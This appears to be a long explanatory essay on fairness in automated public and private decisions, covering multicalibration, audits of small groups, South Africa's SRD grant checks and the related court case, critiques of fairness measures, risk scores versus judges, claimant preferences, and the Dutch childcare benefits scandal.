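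A developer can start with any existing score. A program searches for a group and a range of scores where predictions are too high or too low on average, corrects them, and repeats the search until no large error remains. In the bank example, the correction reduces the mean squared error from 0.16 to about 0.126. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved more generally that a developer can make a score multicalibrated without increasing its mean squared error.

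Multicalibration corrects only the errors that arise when a model learns from data, and assumes the data record the right outcome. If a hospital predicts medical costs instead of illness, a multicalibrated score will predict costs accurately for many small groups but still understate how ill some of them are.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta has added the method to hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. Earlier versions required engineers to list the groups to protect, but engineers often had no settled list, and legal or policy changes could alter it. Meta's version needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and searches for badly calibrated groups itself. In live tests it beat a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models. This is good evidence that the method works at scale and can improve predictions,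 but it doesn't show that any disadvantaged group received better decisions.

### Groups too small to test

The guarantee that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove covers only groups above a minimum share of the population, and greater precision requires much more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that if the number of groups can grow as the standard gets stricter, the data needed increases about eightfold each time the permitted error is halved. For a short, fixed list of groups, four times as much data is enough.

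Few public offices have enough data to measure error rates reliably for small groups. Amsterdam's pilot covered about 1,600 welfare applications. Dividing them by sex, nationality, parenthood and four age bands would give 32 groups with an average of 50 applications each. If 7 percent of applications deserved investigation, each group would contain three or four such cases on average, and its false negative rate would be calculated from those cases alone.

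Some groups are so small that no result could prove discrimination. Suppose software refuses half of all applicants and all four members of some subgroup. If each member had the same 50 percent chance of refusal as everyone else, all four would be refused 6.25 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if chance would produce it less than 5 percent of the time, so this one would not qualify. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how large a share of a group the software would have to refuse before an auditor could draw a conclusion.

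An auditor who finds no significant disparity can easily mislead people. Roy and colleagues point out that a clean result can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor looked at the wrong features, or that the group was too small, and that the report looks the same whichever is true. In their demonstration with invented patients, their test for the cause of a disparity gave the right answer in all 144 controlled cases, but when they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it failed in all 48 cases without warning.

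*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends that auditors call such groups unresolved rather than fair. Auditors can collect more data or pool similar groups, although pooling may hide the people they are worried about. When neither works, they should examine the decision process itself, including the features it uses and how the institution behaves. For example, an auditor can discover just by reading a form that it has no option for applicants without a fixed address.

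### People who never enter the data

Some people are missing from the data altogether. Roy and colleagues note that developers train most early-warning software for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on data from adults, whose vital signs differ sharply from those of newborns. An auditor who has only adults' records can't measure how badly this software would perform on newborns.

A benefits office calculates its error rates from the applications it receives, so those rates leave out people who qualify but never apply. If the office makes its form harder to complete, people who struggle with forms will stop applying, and its recorded error rates may even fall.

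South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows how many people this can affect. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for unemployed adults aged 18 to 59. It paid 350 rand a month at first and now pays 370 rand, or about 23 US dollars. *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), by a think tank called the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), compares the grant with the official food poverty line of 855 rand a month. The IEJ and #PayTheGrants, a group that campaigns for access to social grants, challenged the grant's rules in court. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), High Court judge Leonard Twala traced how the government had tightened those rules.

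Since April 2022, people have been able to apply for the grant only online. Officials told the court that the process was quick and that anyone without a smartphone could borrow one from friends, relatives or, in rural areas, their chief. Twala replied that many people poor enough to qualify have no smartphone, computer or internet access, and that some rural areas lack a reliable signal. Applicants for the country's other social grants can get help in person at an office.

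### How the grant's checks work

Two automated checks determine whether an applicant is poor enough for a grant. The first searches government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, for signs of other support. The second looks up the total deposited in the applicant's bank account that month. If the deposits exceed 624 rand, SASSA, the agency that runs the grants, refuses the application. If the two checks disagree, the bank check prevails. Applicants must pass again every month to be paid, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*.

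The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) uses written rules, rather than a trained model, to decide who gets the grant. The main problem is that the rules count any deposit as income, whatever it is for. Suppose a woman with no earnings receives 700 rand from her brother for their mother's funeral and pays it to the undertaker the next day. She has nothing left to live on, but she loses that month's grant because the deposit was above the income limit.

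Between March and April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), a Wits University article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, says the new digital process caused the number of recipients to fall from 16 million to 5.6 million. But the 16 million figure is from the grant's early stages, not the month before the change. The April 2022 regulations also cut the income limit from 595 to 350 rand, so the figures can't show how much of the fall was due to online-only applications.

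Another lawsuit led the government to raise the income limit to 624 rand in August 2022. In March 2023, 14 million people applied and the agency approved 8.3 million. The government itself estimated that 18.3 million people of the right age had incomes below the limit. By that estimate, more than 4 million eligible people did not apply, even if every applicant qualified, and about 10 million went without the grant. These figures are rough because the 18.3 million may include people whom other rules exclude, such as those who already receive a different grant for themselves.

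### Exclusion errors and inclusion errors

An exclusion error is denying something to a person who is entitled to it, and an inclusion error is giving it to a person who is not. When software flags ineligible applicants, an exclusion error is a false positive and an inclusion error is a false negative.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a grant and 800 of them are entitled to it. The office refuses anyone whose monthly deposits are above a limit, which it can set low or high.

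| | Low limit | High limit |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled and paid | 520 | 720 |
| Entitled but refused (exclusion errors) | 280 | 80 |
| Not entitled but paid (inclusion errors) | 20 | 80 |
| Not entitled and refused | 180 | 120 |
| Share of payments made in error | 3.7% | 10% |

Raising the limit gets the grant to 200 more entitled people, but also to 60 more who are ineligible. The low limit is better only if paying one ineligible person does more harm than refusing 3.3 entitled ones. A finance ministry might still prefer the low limit, because it costs less and a smaller share of payments goes to ineligible people. At 370 rand per grant, the low limit saves the office 96,200 rand a month, but entitled people should have received 77 percent of that money.

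Better information can reduce both errors at once. If the office could distinguish wages from gifts and loans, it could pay the woman who received money for a funeral and still refuse someone with a steady income. Letting people submit new evidence when they appeal would also correct some exclusion errors without changing the limit for everyone.

The best-known estimate of exclusion errors in the South African grant comes from a 2021 report by SALDRU, a university research unit, and a team from the National Treasury. It suggested that the checks wrongly rejected 35 percent of eligible applicants, or 4.5 million of 13 million. This estimate is based on the age of the unemployment records, which were one to two years old in a country where people often move in and out of work, not on a count of wrongly refused people. It also predates the April 2022 rules. The judgment gives no comparable estimate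 of how many ineligible people the checks kept out.

### The High Court's ruling

In January 2025 Twala ruled that much of the system was unconstitutional. He agreed with the government that a publicly funded program needs safeguards against fraud, and he let it keep asking applicants how they support themselves. But he found the online-only rule unreasonable and ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices too. He also ruled that income means regular earnings from work, business or investments. Under his ruling, financial support counts only if it is regular and the person has a legal right to it, so a brother's gift would not count.

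Twala struck down both automated checks. The two sides agreed that the databases were unreliable, and the agency had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports. The rules also barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal, which the government conceded was too restrictive. In a given month, 10 to 15 percent of approved applicants received nothing. Twala ordered plans to fix the payment delays and to raise both the grant and the income limit over time.

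Twala also found that the government used the checks to keep eligible people out and save money. The Treasury denied this, saying the checks were meant only to remove people who did not qualify. The evidence that eligible people were excluded is stronger than the evidence about motive. Twala inferred the motive largely from the government's continued use of checks it knew were inaccurate, and from a budget too small to cover everyone who qualified. He wrote that the government had budgeted for 10.5 million people, but the 33.6 billion rand set aside for 2024/25 would pay only about 7.6 million people 370 rand a month for a year.

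### The government's defense

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026. Herman van Eeden, who represented the social development department and SASSA, told the judges that the system handles about 15 million people a month and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". This is a serious point, because checking each case for only ten minutes would take officials 2.5 million hours a month, the full-time work of more than 15,000 people.

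The Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable evidence of income available, and argued that without it the government would pay people who don't need help. Its lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, accepted that no system of this size is perfect. The government said that people it had wrongly refused because of outdated records could appeal and have them corrected.

The Treasury's other main argument was cost. GroundUp reports Marcus as saying that the changes IEJ wanted would cost between 93 and 139 billion rand a year, but *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) gives the upper figure as 109 billion. The government already spends about 250 billion rand a year on social grants, and Marcus argued that elected officials, not judges, should decide how to divide a limited budget.

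These estimates include the cost of raising the grant and the income limit as well as ending wrongful refusals. Paying the present 370 rand to all 18.3 million people, rather than to the 8.5 million who get it now, would cost roughly 44 billion rand more a year. That is less than half the Treasury's lowest estimate, but it would more than double the grant's current cost.

Jason Brickhill, who represented IEJ and #PayTheGrants, replied that a government short of money should openly narrow the eligibility rules. This seems right, even if the Treasury's figures are correct. A lower income limit would direct the money to the poorest people, whereas outdated records exclude people however poor they are. A lower limit would also let voters see whom the government had decided not to help.

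Brickhill also said that in-person applications would be an extra option for the minority who can't apply online, and that current recipients would keep their grants. If so, this part of the ruling would not cause paralysis. Two of the judges also seemed to doubt the online-only rule. One asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at an office. Marcus pointed to self-service kiosks, but Brickhill said the agency had only piloted them in some offices.

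The government's objection is stronger on the checks themselves. Twala struck down both without saying what should replace them, which leaves the agency with little more than applicants' declarations and questionnaire answers. A narrower order might have kept the bank check but required the agency to ignore gifts, loans and money held for other people. IEJ and #PayTheGrants had proposed a similar fallback, under which the agency would disregard the bank results until it had fixed these faults.

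The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled by November 25, when *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that about 8 million people were receiving the grant. The government has extended the grant until March 2028, but says it can't complete a permanent replacement until the court rules.

### Refused everywhere

When one employer wrongly rejects someone, that person can usually apply to another, but this helps much less if both employers use the same software. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20 percent of them. If the employers' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject a given person is about one in 10 million. If all ten use the same software on the same information, they all reject the same 200 people. If five use one product and five use another,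 with unrelated errors, all ten reject about 40 people.

Each employer's audit would show the same 20 percent error rate in all three cases. Finding the people whom every employer rejected would require combining records from several employers, which competitors have little reason to share. In a US lawsuit against Workday, whose hiring software many employers use, an applicant says he was repeatedly rejected in this way.

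Sharing software can still reduce mistakes overall. If the common product wrongly rejected only 5 percent of qualified people, the ten employers would make 500 wrong rejections instead of 2,000. But all ten would reject the same 50 people, whereas almost nobody would be rejected by all ten under the separate, less accurate systems. Anyone who thinks that ten rejections do more than ten times the harm of one might reasonably prefer the separate systems.

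Different products may still make similar mistakes. In the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues, most of the later language models were slightly biased in the same direction. This suggests that an employer can't assume a second model will correct the first one's bias, though it doesn't show that the models rejected the same individuals.

South Africa checks applicants against the same records each month and again when they appeal. If 35 percent of eligible applicants were wrongly refused each month by chance, only about 4 percent would be refused three months in a row. If the refusals were caused by outdated records that nobody corrected, the full 35 percent would be refused all three months.

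Brickhill told the appeal court that people file about a million appeals a month and that 99 percent fail. He called this a sign of a broken system, but it could also mean that most of the original refusals were correct. The appeal results don't show which is true because, as van Eeden described the process, the tribunal checks appeals against information from the databases. An applicant whose record is wrong therefore has to get it corrected first, often by a different government office.

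IEJ says that the Treasury has also pressed SASSA to use similar checks for grants to children, older people and people with disabilities. Many poor households pool their money, and the bank check can count the same money again when one member passes it to another. If the checks are extended to these grants, a household could lose several grants to this mistake instead of one.

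## Who chooses the goal and who bears the errors

South Africa's government decides what its checks on grant applicants should detect, and poor applicants lose money when the checks are wrong. Most fairness measures take an institution's goal as given and test only whether the system pursues it evenly across groups. Kasy and Abebe (2020) object in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that this builds the decision-maker's interests into the definition of fairness.

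### Merit as the decision-maker defines it

Kasy and Abebe use a few symbols to describe any selection. W is 1 if the decision-maker chooses a person, for example by hiring them, and 0 if not. M is the person's "merit", which means whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as the revenue a worker would bring in. Choosing someone has a cost c, such as a wage. The decision-maker wants to maximize

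μ = E[W × (M − c)]

where E is the average over everyone under consideration. Nobody can observe M in advance, so the decision-maker predicts it from each person's data x and chooses everyone whose predicted merit m(x) is greater than c. M is therefore the system's target.

Their main example of a fairness measure is predictive parity, or equal precision. In their notation it compares average merit among the people chosen from each group:

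E[M | W = 1, A = a] = E[M | W = 1, A = b]

Suppose each applicant either has merit (1) or lacks it (0), and a profit-maximizing employer predicts perfectly who has it. Everyone hired has merit, so average merit among those hired is 1 in both groups, and the employer counts as fair. Error rates are also equal, since the employer makes no errors. Yet the employer may hire 60 percent of one group and 5 percent of the other. By these measures, an employer can be unfair only by falling short of maximum profit, whether through prejudice, poor measurement of merit or imperfect prediction.

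*Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (Kasy, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that promotes the employees its software predicts will add most to profits. The software passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will have to care for elderly relatives, which could limit their work outside regular hours. An economist who defines bias as a departure from profit maximization would find no bias here.

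Kasy and Abebe draw three criticisms from this. Fairness measures legitimize any inequality that merit can explain, wherever the differences in merit came from. They cover only treatment within one system, so unequal treatment that makes up for disadvantages elsewhere counts as unfair. And they compare groups, which can hide great inequality within each group.

The argument doesn't apply to every measure of fairness. The definition of equal selection rates, for example, doesn't involve merit, as Kasy and Abebe acknowledge. Merit also isn't always only the decision-maker's private interest, since patients benefit too when a hospital hires only competent surgeons.

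Kasy also considers the objection that it seems odd for these measures to conflict with one another and with profit if they all express the decision-maker's interests. He replies that the conflicts disappear as profit approaches its maximum. That maximum must be what an employer could earn with nearly perfect predictions, because the measures do conflict at realistic levels of accuracy.

### Judging a system by its effect on inequality

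Kasy and Abebe propose asking what a system does to the lives of the people it affects. They use Y for the outcome that the person cares about, such as income or time in jail. Y¹ is that outcome if the decision-maker chooses the person, and Y⁰ is the outcome if not, so

Y = W × Y¹ + (1 − W) × Y⁰

An analyst then estimates how a new system would change the distribution of Y across the whole population, including people the system never scores.

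In one example, an advantaged group has one unit of income from other sources and a disadvantaged group has none. A job adds one unit. The employer can identify qualified applicants perfectly but gets a subsidy for hiring disadvantaged ones, so it hires every disadvantaged applicant. The table is based on 100 people of each kind.

| | Income with the subsidy | Income without it |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, qualified | 2 | 2 |
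| Advantaged, unqualified | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, qualified | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unqualified | 1 | 0 |

With the subsidy, everyone hired from the advantaged group is qualified, compared with half of those hired from the other group, so the employer fails predictive parity. Ending the subsidy makes the hiring fair by that measure, but it also doubles the gap between the groups' average incomes, from 0.5 to 1, and leaves 100 people with nothing. The example shows that hiring can become fairer by this measure while incomes become less equal. It doesn't show that the subsidy is a good policy, because it leaves out whoever pays for the subsidy and anyone who depends on the unqualified workers' performance.

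Kasy and Abebe also tried this on the COMPAS data. They estimated how risk scores affected time in jail and compared the actual scores with two alternatives.

| | Gap in precision | Average days in jail, Black / white | Range of the middle half of defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores one point lower for Black and one point higher for white defendants | 12 points | 49 / 37 | 24 days |
| Actual scores | 4 points | 53 / 29 | 25 days |
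| Perfect prediction | 0 points | 66 / 43 | 60 days |

They write that inequality rises at each step, both between and within racial groups. Their figures support this only in part. The racial gap in jail time roughly doubles between the first row and the second, from 12 to 23.5 days. Perfect prediction increases inequality among defendants as a whole, but leaves the racial gap at 23 days. The estimates also assume that, among people with similar records, the scores are unrelated to anything else that affects jail time. In their slides on the same work, *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, Abebe and Kasy (2021) call this assumption "not credible, but useful for illustration".

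### Whose welfare would have to count

Their other proposal is to ask who has the power to set the goal. Whoever owns the data and the software usually does. To see whom a goal serves, Kasy and Abebe work backward from the decisions. They ask how much each person's welfare would have to count for those decisions to be the best ones. If ω(x) is the weight on the welfare of people with data x, then choosing those people is optimal only if

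ω(x) ≥ c / E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x]

and refusing them is optimal only if ω(x) is no greater than that amount.

Suppose a place in a clinic's care program costs 1,000 euros and would give Rosa ten more healthy days next year, but Carl only four. The clinic enrolls Carl and refuses Rosa because its software predicts that Carl will have higher medical bills. This choice is optimal only if one of Carl's healthy days is worth at least 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 euros and one of Rosa's at most 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 euros. The clinic is acting as if Carl's health mattered at least two and a half times as much as Rosa's. The US hospital that chose patients by predicted cost may have made similar choices without anyone intending to value Black patients less.

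Kasy and Abebe treat these weights as a measure of people's social power. The calculation needs a good estimate of how much each person would gain, and few institutions have one. The calculation also can't distinguish a clinic that cares less about Rosa from one that misjudged how much the program would help her.

The weights also don't determine who was entitled to choose the goal. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that this question comes before fairness, because a fair and accurate decision can still come from someone with no right to make it. They are concerned with new power, such as the influence over detention that Northpointe gained when courts adopted COMPAS, which had previously belonged to the state. They don't think every system needs fresh authorization, since employers, for example, already have a lawful power to hire.

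### Looking beyond the software

Narayanan calls it a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair, because fairness is a property of the whole institution that makes the decision. He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, people could still object to jailing someone for a crime they might commit, or to a score that a defendant can't understand or challenge.

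A narrow focus on bias can help vendors of hiring software. Many advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that scored everyone this arbitrarily could pass a test of group fairness.

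The effect of a score also depends on the officials who use it. When Kentucky introduced a risk assessment for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants overall, though both groups saw similar increases in release within any one county. The disparity arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, which nobody could have found by examining the software.

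Narayanan wants researchers to study how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies", which include the software, the officials and the appeals process. Software needs an explicit goal in advance, but administrators often discover what they value only by comparing actual policies. If nobody states the goal, the developers may choose whatever is easiest to predict. He suggests setting goals while building and testing the model, so that officials and the public can see what each goal would mean in practice.

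In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) applies a similar argument to the conflict between fairness measures. A perfect risk score would satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute. But recorded reoffending was more common among Black defendants, so courts that acted on the score would still jail a larger share of them than of white defendants. Green attributes much of the underlying difference in risk to past and present discrimination.

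Green therefore recommends reforms both before and after the decision. Governments can reduce the differences in risk beforehand, for example by improving access to education and housing. They can also make a high score less harmful afterward, by offering support instead of jail or by detaining fewer people at any level of risk. Green cites several places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. He considers software only after these reforms, and finds some uses for it, such as clearing old criminal records automatically.

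This escapes the dilemma only in a loose sense. The measures still conflict for any decisions that remain, although less depends on those decisions. A judge with a defendant in court this morning can't wait for better schools and still needs some way to decide.

### The case against deciding by prediction

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticizes systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. COMPAS is an example. The definition excludes Amsterdam's Smart Check, because it imitated investigators' past verdicts, and South Africa's written rules. The paper doesn't claim that systems outside its definition are legitimate.

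In one thought experiment, a state abolishes its minimum driving age and licenses anyone who passes a driving test and whom a model rates as a low accident risk. The state expects 15 percent fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10 percent more teenagers with licenses. But wealth and neighborhood predict accidents, so the state refuses poor teenagers more often. Some families move house to improve their scores. Because accidents are rare, the developers trained the model on speeding violations instead, and it works less well than they promised. Teenagers who fail can appeal, but nobody can tell them what to dispute.

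These consequences are imaginary, but Wang and colleagues found real examples of the same problems. Epic, a US health technology company, said that its sepsis software would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't at least 76 percent of the time. A later study found that it did so 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, using 1.5 million cases from about 300 places. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the tool's thresholds led courts there to detain too many people.

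Other problems are harder to fix with better data. The decision can change the outcome, as when a high bail amount makes a defendant more likely to reoffend. Staffing a proper appeals process uses up some of the savings that justified the software.

Wang and colleagues examined eight prominent systems and found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws on their list in each one. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show otherwise. They picked the eight for their importance, not at random, and some of the evidence is circumstantial. Most of the flaws also affect human decisions. Judges, for example, can misjudge risk and hold prejudices that nobody has measured. Presuming that a system is illegitimate is most reasonable where a refusal does serious harm and the developer has no evidence that the predictions improve on existing practice.

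### Better predictions or more places

An institution that wants to help more people may not need better predictions at all. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare improving a model with serving more people. Their measure of success is the share of the neediest people whom a program reaches. They define a prediction-access ratio:

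value of slightly more capacity ÷ value of slightly better prediction

Capacity is the share of the population that the office can serve. Prediction quality is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. A ratio of 2 means that one more percentage point of capacity reaches twice as many needy people as one more point of R². The office should then expand capacity unless a point of it costs more than twice as much as a point of R².

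In the paper's mathematical model, the ratio is at least 1 when between 3 and 50 percent of the population is in need, the office can serve no more people than are in need, and R² is between 15 and 85 percent. Better prediction matters most when the office knows almost nothing about who needs help or when its choices are already nearly perfect.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues checked this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model explained 15 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind. Of 1,000 new jobseekers, about 150 would be out of work for more than a year. Offering help to the 100 with the highest predicted risk would reach about 42 of those 150, and offering it to 250 would reach about 84. Reaching three quarters of the 150 would mean helping roughly 400 people. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet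 of paper reached only 1 to 8 percent fewer of the people in need than the complex model.

The prediction was still useful, since choosing 250 people at random would have reached only about 38 of the 150. The model also measures how many people are reached rather than how many are helped, and it assumes that selecting someone by mistake does no harm. That assumption is reasonable when offering job counseling but not when investigating fraud, where greater capacity puts more people under suspicion.

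### The case for scores

Without a score, a judge or caseworker still has to guess what someone will do, and evidence that simple statistics can match or beat such guesses goes back a century. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a method that the sociologist Ernest Burgess devised for Illinois parole cases in the 1920s. Burgess scored each prisoner by counting how many of 21 favorable factors applied to him. Of the 68 men who scored at least 16, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 who scored below five. Two prison psychiatrists who judged the same kind of cases did no better overall. Burgess wanted to use his method to argue for more generous parole.

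A review of 136 later comparisons found that formulas were clearly more accurate than experts in 46 percent and about as accurate in 48 percent. Experts were clearly better in fewer than 6 percent.

Recht accepts this evidence but argues that the comparisons are set up so that statistical rules win. They involve a few possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a score for average success. Among people with identical data, the best prediction on average depends only on how often the outcome occurs, so a good statistical rule wins almost by definition. An expert may notice something that isn't in the data. If a man goes to the movies on nine Fridays out of ten, a formula will predict that he'll go this week, even if he has just broken his leg. In the studies, though, noticing such things didn't help experts often enough to make up for their other mistakes.

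*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges' bail decisions with a model's predictions. In its simulations, following the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. The model could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities, contrary to the common charge that greater accuracy must harm minorities.

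Software is also easier to examine than a judge. An auditor can run the same case through it repeatedly, changing one detail at a time, and developers can correct a fault for every future case at once. Prejudice among hundreds of judges is harder to find and correct. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, reports that judges in its data were 3.6 percentage points more likely to require money bail from Black defendants than from white ones. A gap like this doesn't prove prejudice by itself, but getting rid of the software wouldn't close the gap.

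Critics reply that the bail study doesn't settle how many people a court should jail. Narayanan points to a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. This is a strong argument against present detention rates, but it doesn't favor judges over scores, because anyone who thinks courts jail too many people has reason to want the 41.9 percent reduction.

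The more damaging criticism is that these gains come from a simulation in which courts follow the model's recommendations. Real judges often don't, and Green notes that pretrial tools haven't reliably reduced crime where courts have adopted them. Judges sometimes overrule a score for moral reasons that the model leaves out, such as a defendant's youth. Narayanan cites *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which found that 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently by using information it lacked. Discretion is therefore worth keeping for some judges, though it's hard to know in advance which ones.

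A recommendation can also change decisions without giving anyone better information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 50 percent in borderline cases. A likely reason is that judges expected less blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime. A court that wants to jail fewer people could use this effect deliberately, but a tool that recommended detention too often might protect judges from blame for being harsh in the same way.

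### What benefit recipients think

People may judge a decision system's errors differently depending on whether it will decide their own cases. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about replacing officials with software that would decide welfare claims faster but wrongly reject more people.

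In a representative US sample, people would on average accept a rise of about 2.4 percentage points in the rate of wrongful rejections for each week saved. In Britain the figure was 5 points. Benefit claimants were less willing than others to let software decide, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale in both countries. In a further US survey, claimants and non-claimants cared similarly about accuracy, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight, even though they are the ones waiting for the money.

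Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness to accept software, by 6.4 points in the US and by 4.2 points in Britain, where the researchers paid participants for accurate guesses. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were nearly right on average. Having claimed benefits in the past or knowing a claimant made no detectable difference to non-claimants' accuracy.

A right to appeal to a human official had no significant effect on preferences either, so a government can't assume that adding one will win claimants over. The choices were hypothetical and the differences modest, and many claimants would accept some of the trade-offs. But claimants are a minority in most populations, so a government that based its error rates on national opinion would mostly be following people who don't bear the errors.

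### Four questions for any system

A legislature, an agency or a software company may choose the outcome that a system predicts, and in any of these cases the people affected may have no say. Whoever chooses the outcome should be identifiable and able to explain why it is the right one to predict.

Narayanan observes that employers mostly use automated personality tests and video interviews to hire for low-paid jobs, such as retail and call center work, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who design them. Comparing groups within the applicant pool can't reveal this difference in who is scored, because the better-paid workers aren't in the pool.

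The point at which an investigation is worthwhile depends on whose losses the office counts. Suppose a needless investigation costs a welfare office 100 euros in staff time and does the applicant 400 euros' worth of harm, while a missed error costs the office 500 euros. If the office counts only its own costs, it should investigate anyone whose chance of an error is above 100 ÷ 600, or about 17 percent. If it also counts the harm to the applicant, the threshold rises to 500 ÷ 1,000, or 50 percent. The office investigates applicants between the two thresholds only because it leaves out the harm to them. In a program that offers help, by contrast, the people the software misses bear most of the harm.

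Critics can press for a system to be stopped, but the decision often belongs to the government or company behind it. Oregon dropped a tool for screening families in child welfare cases after public criticism of a similar one in Pennsylvania, and Epic stopped selling its standard sepsis software after researchers and reporters exposed its weaknesses. Amsterdam's Participation Council could only ask the city to end Smart Check, and the city went ahead with the pilot.

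## Fraud detection and social scoring by governments

A benefit recipient can't switch to another government the way a rejected job applicant can try another employer. A government can also demand back money that a family has already spent. When it uses software to decide whom to pursue, it is exercising social control, which means monitoring, sorting and sanctioning people so that they comply with an institution's rules.

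Service delivery instead aims to get people what they are entitled to. A welfare office is delivering a service when it reads tax records to pay people automatically, but it is exercising control when it searches the same records for people it has overpaid. Ordinary law enforcement also sanctions people, but it starts from evidence that a particular person broke a particular law, and the state must prove its case before punishing anyone. Fraud-detection software often screens everyone, and the office may then stop or reclaim payments unless the recipient can prove the payments were correct.

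### How much fraud there is

Benefit systems need some checks because fraud is real. The British Department for Work and Pensions spent £311.2 billion on benefits and state pensions in 2025–26. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives estimated overpayments of £6.8 billion from fraud, £2.0 billion from claimants' mistakes and £1.1 billion from officials' mistakes. Overpayments made up 8.5 percent of the department's spending on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes.

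These estimates come from checks on samples of claims, and "fraud" includes cases where officials only suspect dishonesty. The auditor also disputes some labels. If a claimant fails to declare income from another benefit, the department sometimes records a claimant error, even though its own files show that income.

Errors also leave people short of money. Officials underpaid claimants by £1.2 billion, and claimants missed out on another £3.7 billion through their own mistakes. A model designed to detect only overpayments won't find these errors.

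In the 2016 British Social Attitudes survey, 61 percent of respondents thought it was wrong to use legal loopholes to claim more benefits, while 48 percent thought it was wrong to use them to pay less tax. A government that ignored outright fraud would probably lose public support for benefits.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and pay part of the fees themselves. In 2013 journalists revealed that organized fraudsters had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register briefly and claim benefits. Politicians demanded tougher checks, and the tax authority, which paid the benefit, began using a model to estimate the risk that each application was incorrect.

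Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but received no explanation of the scores. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Low-income families also tended to score higher.

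Most of the harm came from how the tax authority treated parents after they were flagged. If a mother received 12,000 euros in benefit but could prove that she had paid only 700 of the 1,000 euros she owed the childcare provider herself, the authority reclaimed the whole 12,000 euros, forty times the missing amount. It believed that the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. If officials decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused the usual payment plan. Families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes.

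Such a penalty raises the right threshold for flagging a case, which is F/(F + M), where F is the harm of a wrong flag and M is the harm of a missed error. If a needless check does 100 euros' worth of harm and a missed error does 900, the threshold is 10 percent. But if one wrong flag in ten also leads to a wrongful demand for 12,000 euros, F rises to 1,300 and the threshold to 59 percent.

Removing nationality from the model would have ended one form of discrimination, but parents would still have lost a year's benefit over a small gap in their paperwork. Many victims had no connection with the model. Investigators who suspected a childcare agency of fraud sometimes stopped payments to all the parents who used it. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges.

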